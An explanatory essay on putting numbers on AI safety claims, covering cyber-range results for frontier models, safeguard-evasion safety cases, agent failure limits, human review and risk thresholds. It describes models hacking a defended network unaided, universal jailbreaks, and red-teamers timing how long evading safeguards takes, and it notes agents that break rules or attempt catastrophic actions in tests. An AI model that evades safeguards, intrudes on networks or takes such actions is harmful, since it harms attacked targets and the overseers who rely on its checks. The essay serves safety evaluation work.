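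That network was small and weakly defended. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), two OpenAI models have since solved a much better defended network in every completed run. The institute had not planted a way in, and nobody helped the models. The table takes the number of runs from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) and the times and costs from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

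| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the success rate from 100% to 92%, but leaving it out is reasonable. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. For a claim about ability, the difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters. Press coverage also emphasised the best run over the typical one. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest run, about a third of the median.

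GPT-5.6 Sol's result is the one that could mislead a developer, because the model never succeeded but may still be capable of the task. If it also had twelve attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 22%, and at that rate an attacker would have a 92% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Thesis9 reports that the institute thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

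A safety case needs an upper bound on the attacker's success rate per attempt, and how low that bound must be depends on how many attempts the attacker can afford. At $168 per attempt, $10,000 pays for 59 attempts. The table shows the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once at three per-attempt success rates, and how much testing it would take to rule out each rate. It assumes that attempts are independent and that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones.

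| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success for $10,000 | Failed attempts needed to rule out this rate | Cost of that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 | $9,900 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 | $500,000 |

If a tester spends only as much as the attacker and sees no successes, the test rules out only success rates so high that the attacker would almost certainly succeed. Even the half-million-dollar test would cover one network, while an attacker can choose among thousands.

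Developers therefore usually test for inability on easier tasks. Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the least demanding ways to cause harm, because a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage the harder ones. This works only if the same tasks are hard for people and for models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges labelled easy, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Chance may explain part of this pattern, but a developer who relied on Sol's low score on the easy challenges would have expected a much lower score on the hard ones. Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in another set at least once. This kind of figure is more useful for an inability claim, provided readers also know the number of attempts.

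The conditions of a test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. The institute switched off the safeguards on the OpenAI models, which is correct for an inability claim. Other conditions made Zero Energy easier than intended. No security staff were watching the network, one Windows protection for stored passwords was off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without having to break in. But the models had no internet access or human guidance, and the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The easier conditions are good reasons not to conclude that the models could break into any company, but they are weak support for an inability claim, because the developer would have to show that the missing defences would have stopped the attack.

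*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments and that later ones mostly would not. Inability arguments about cyberattacks already no longer work for OpenAI's best models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said the model was its first to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework (OpenAI, 2026). The case for releasing such a model has to rest on its safeguards.

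### Claiming that safeguards prevent misuse

Before the release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction of 79%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need on average about 12 attempts per answer instead of 2.4. Someone who needed 20 answers would have to make about 235 attempts instead of 49, giving OpenAI more chances to notice the account through its monitoring.

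This calculation fails if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that works for nearly all of them. Suppose one attacker spends five hours on each of 20 answers, while another spends 80 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then gets all 20 in minutes. The second attacker has no answers after 79 hours but finishes almost 20 hours sooner than the first, and a success rate per attempt would not show this.

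In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure the effort needed to evade a model's safeguards. Red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many answers each person has obtained against the hours spent evading the safeguards. Each answer counts for between 0 and 1, depending on how useful it is compared with the answer of a model without safeguards. If the developer would have banned a red-teamer's account, that person's total hours also include the time needed to get a new one.

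The developer then asks how many people would put in that much effort. Suppose, for example, that anyone who completes a certain project has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and that fewer people are willing to try it the longer it takes.

| Situation | Time the project takes | People a year willing to spend it | Expected disasters a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 6 months | 2 | 0.1 |
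| Assistant without safeguards | 1 month | 50 | 2.5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 3 months | 10 | 0.5 |

The assistant adds 2.4 expected disasters a year without safeguards and 0.4 with them. The developer could truthfully say that the safeguards remove 83% of the added risk, and a critic that the safeguarded assistant makes disasters five times as likely as before. For the safety case, Clymer and colleagues compare the added harm with a limit set beforehand, so the developer would multiply 0.4 by the harm from each disaster and compare the result with that limit.

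The number of people attacking matters as well as their skill. If each person who tries has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a red team of 20 has a 98% chance of finding none. Among 10,000 users who try, about ten will find one, and once one of them publishes it, everyone else can use it. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release, and the developer to fix or restrict the assistant before the estimated risk passes the limit. They allow a month for this, as an arbitrary placeholder. The developer's response time is part of the evidence because, in the example, a published jailbreak that cancelled the effect of the safeguards would add about 0.17 expected disasters if it worked for a month and about 0.01 if it worked for two days.

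The argument also depends on the red team being better than typical attackers and on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. The estimates of how many people would try, and for how long, come partly from expert surveys and are much harder to check than the hours a red team spends.

### Claiming that a system can work unsupervised

A company that lets an AI agent act without approval needs to know how often the agent fails, how often people will use it and how bad each kind of failure is. At a success rate of 99.99%, a million uses a day produce 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the failures are. The table lists kinds of failure for an invented customer service agent, with a limit for each. It also gives the number of uses without such a failure that would confirm each limit at 95% confidence, calculated with the rule of three.

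| Kind of failure | Most the company will accept | Rate per use | Uses needed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has to ask again | 90 a day | 9 in 100,000 | 33,000 |
| Staff have to reverse a wrong action | 10 a day | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| A customer suffers a permanent loss | 1 a year | 1 in 365 million | 1.1 billion |

An agent that met all three limits would have a success rate of about 99.99%, but so would one that caused 100 permanent losses a day. The limit on permanent losses is also the only one that testing cannot realistically confirm, because even the live service would take three years to reach the 1.1 billion uses needed.

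A single safety score can hide the same difference. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, and subtract the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that makes low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that makes high-severity violations in 1%. To distinguish them, a safety case needs a separate limit for each level of severity. In aviation, the allowed probability falls a hundredfold with each step up in severity, and by that standard a fourfold difference in weight between the mildest and worst violations is far too small.

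When tests cannot confirm a low enough rate, the company can remove the agent's ability to cause the harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) proposes a standard description of each agent that a bank uses. The description lists the actions the agent may and may not take, graded by how hard they are to undo. Reading a file has no side effects, adding a case note is reversible, and making a payment is irreversible. If the agent has no access to the payment system, the bank can inspect the access controls to support the claim that the agent will not send money to the wrong account. The claim then does not depend on a failure rate that the bank cannot measure.

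How failures are distributed also matters. If 100 failures a day fall at random, a customer who uses the service ten times a day will see one about every three years. If the agent always fails the same kind of request, customers who make that request will see it fail every time. Failures can also happen together. Hsu and colleagues warn that when a bank builds many agents on one platform, a single mistake, such as a template that gives agents too much access, affects all of them at once.

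Evidence about an agent also expires. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, approval lasts one month or until someone makes a material change to the model, its tools or its controls. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day completes about 30,000 in a month. If it failed none of them, that would show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, but the approval would end by the time this evidence had been collected.

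### Claiming that a person will catch the errors

An AI system can be useful at a much lower success rate if a person checks its work. Checking takes time, however, and some failures get past the checker. If the person redoes every task on which they notice a failure:

time per task = checking time + error rate × share of failures noticed × time to do the task by hand

failures that get through = error rate × share of failures not noticed

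The table applies these formulas to a task that takes an hour by hand and 15 minutes to check.

| System and reviewer | Success rate | Failures noticed | Time per task | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, careful reviewer | 80% | 90% | 26 minutes | 2% |
| Better system, careful reviewer | 95% | 90% | 18 minutes | 0.5% |
| Better system, less careful reviewer | 95% | 60% | 17 minutes | 2% |

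The better system makes 75% fewer errors than the older one, but just as many errors could reach the customer if its reviewer becomes less careful. Long checking times can also cancel the benefit. If checking took 50 minutes instead of 15, a task would take 61 minutes with the older system, slightly longer than doing the work by hand. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of checking its output.

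Hsu and colleagues cite automation research showing that supervisors of competent systems become slow, disengaged and quick to approve. They would therefore classify an agent by what its reviewers actually do. If the records show that reviewers approve almost everything without thought, the bank has to treat the agent as one that acts on its own and asks for help only when uncertain, even if the software requires approval for every action.

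The records can show how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, but not how many errors they miss. To measure that, Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally giving reviewers proposals with deliberate errors, and stopping any they approve from taking effect. This is especially useful when the agent makes few errors. At a success rate of 99.9%, someone who reviews 50 proposals a day receives one with a real error about once every 20 working days, which is too seldom to measure how often they miss errors.

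Such a test also needs enough errors. If reviewers catch 27 out of 30, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. With the older system in the table, the share of failures that get through could be from 0.4% to 5%. Deliberate errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Hsu and colleagues describe it as an open question whether these tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real work.

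### What frameworks and laws put into numbers

AI developers' safety frameworks, the policies that say when a model needs extra precautions, mostly rely on capability thresholds, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). OpenAI's framework is typical. Under it, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

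This definition contains no success rate, number of attempts or budget. That suits a claim about ability, since one success shows that a model can do something. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* advises that a threshold should be specific enough for evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict, and two evaluators could easily disagree about how many systems are "many", or whether a network with no security staff and a faulty router setting is "hardened". Thesis9 reports that the AI Security Institute considers its Zero Energy results to support OpenAI's Critical rating.

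A framework can score risk numerically without setting a limit on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a framework in which the developer scores each model's risk from 1 to 5 and relates the score to a "maximum permissible harm", but never says which score would be too high for release. The review gave the developer 3% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and noted that naming a maximum score would be an easy improvement.

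California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their own capability thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly in numbers, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It describes the likelihood only in words, as a "foreseeable and material" risk. If one developer estimated a one-in-a-million chance of such an incident and another estimated one in a hundred, they could therefore disagree about whether the definition applied to them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

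The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They choose where to set the levels, and may express their estimates in numbers or words.

Hsu and colleagues' September 2026 draft for banks comes closest to a reliability standard. It sets minimum results, called floors, that an agent must meet. An agent that fails a safety floor cannot be approved, however well it performs on average. For example, a coding agent must attempt no catastrophic action during the tests, and an agent that reviews suspicious transactions must invent no facts in its reports.

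The strength of the evidence that an agent meets these floors depends on the number of trials. If an agent attempts no catastrophic action in 20 runs, it could still attempt one in up to 14% of future runs. With 3,000 runs and no attempts, that bound falls to 0.1%. The draft does not set a number of runs, and lists how often to repeat tests as a question for further research. Another floor requires an agent to recognise tasks outside its permitted area at a rate above a "mandatory threshold", but the draft gives no figure for that threshold.

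| Rule or proposal | In numbers | In words |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Nothing | The abilities a model must have |
| SB 53 | The size of a catastrophe | How likely it must be, and the developer's own thresholds |
| RAISE Act | Deadline for reporting incidents | The developer's own thresholds |
| EU Code of Practice | Whatever the developer chooses | The duty to set measurable levels and estimate risk |
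| Hsu and colleagues' draft for banks | No failure rates or numbers of trials | Minimum results that an agent must meet |

Unlike aviation rules, none of them sets a maximum probability of harm. A regulator or company that adopted such a maximum would be setting a risk threshold.

### The case for and against numerical risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they limit the harm itself. A model's abilities are only one cause of risk. The same model is more dangerous if anyone can use it than if only a hundred vetted customers can, but a capability threshold treats both releases alike. Risk thresholds also put different dangers on one scale, so that a company does not spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while accepting a much larger risk from biological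 weapons. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

Regulators in other industries set such limits. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But there is little agreement on the acceptable risk of large disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people varied by a factor of 100,000, from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

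Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting the absolute rather than the relative increase in risk, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The limit also has to cover a stated set of dangers. Otherwise, an AI developer could divide a model's dangers into ten categories, apply the same limit to each, and accept ten times as much risk in total. American rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, and later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million.

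The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Suppose a regulator allows a model to raise the yearly chance of a certain catastrophic attack by at most one in 1,000. A developer estimates that 20 groups a year would try with the model's help, and that this help would add one in 200,000 to each group's chance of success. The total is one in 10,000, a tenth of the limit. But if the number of groups and the added chance could each be ten times higher or lower, the total could be anything from one in a million to one in 100, which is ten times the limit. No experiment could settle the matter. For 20 groups, the limit allows an added chance of at most one in 20,000 each, and to confirm that the real figure is below even that, researchers would have to watch 60,000 groups try and fail.

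Goemans and colleagues express the main claim of their safety case in words because, they argue, tying test results to a numerical limit would suggest a rigour that the field does not have. Koessler and colleagues add that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that uncertain methods make this easy. They suggest asking separate experts about each stage of an attack, so that no one person can steer the overall estimate.

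As a compromise, they recommend that developers set risk thresholds, use them to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and base most decisions on tests of those capabilities. In the example, the developer cannot test for an added chance of one in 20,000, but it can ask which stage of the attack stops most groups today and test whether the model helps with that stage. The estimate then affects where the developer sets the capability threshold, and an error in the estimate matters less if the threshold is cautious.

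Later work has tried to improve the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks each scenario down into how often someone starts an attack, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it would do, and uses test results to estimate how AI changes these figures. Numerical predictions can be checked against events. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten and yearly losses do not change, the model needs revising. This check works for common crimes but not for disasters that have never happened. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that researchers have applied the approach to nine kinds of cyber risk, but still calls risk modelling for advanced AI "nascent" compared with that in other safety-critical industries. It adds that too little research has examined when expert judgement can substitute for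 missing data.

The objection is much weaker for everyday failures. A bank can count how often an agent makes a wrong entry and how many errors its reviewers miss, so it can already set numerical limits for both. For catastrophic misuse, risk estimates are more useful as ranges whose assumptions others can challenge than as pass marks. A company that chooses both the limit and the method of estimating risk can meet almost any limit it sets. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.
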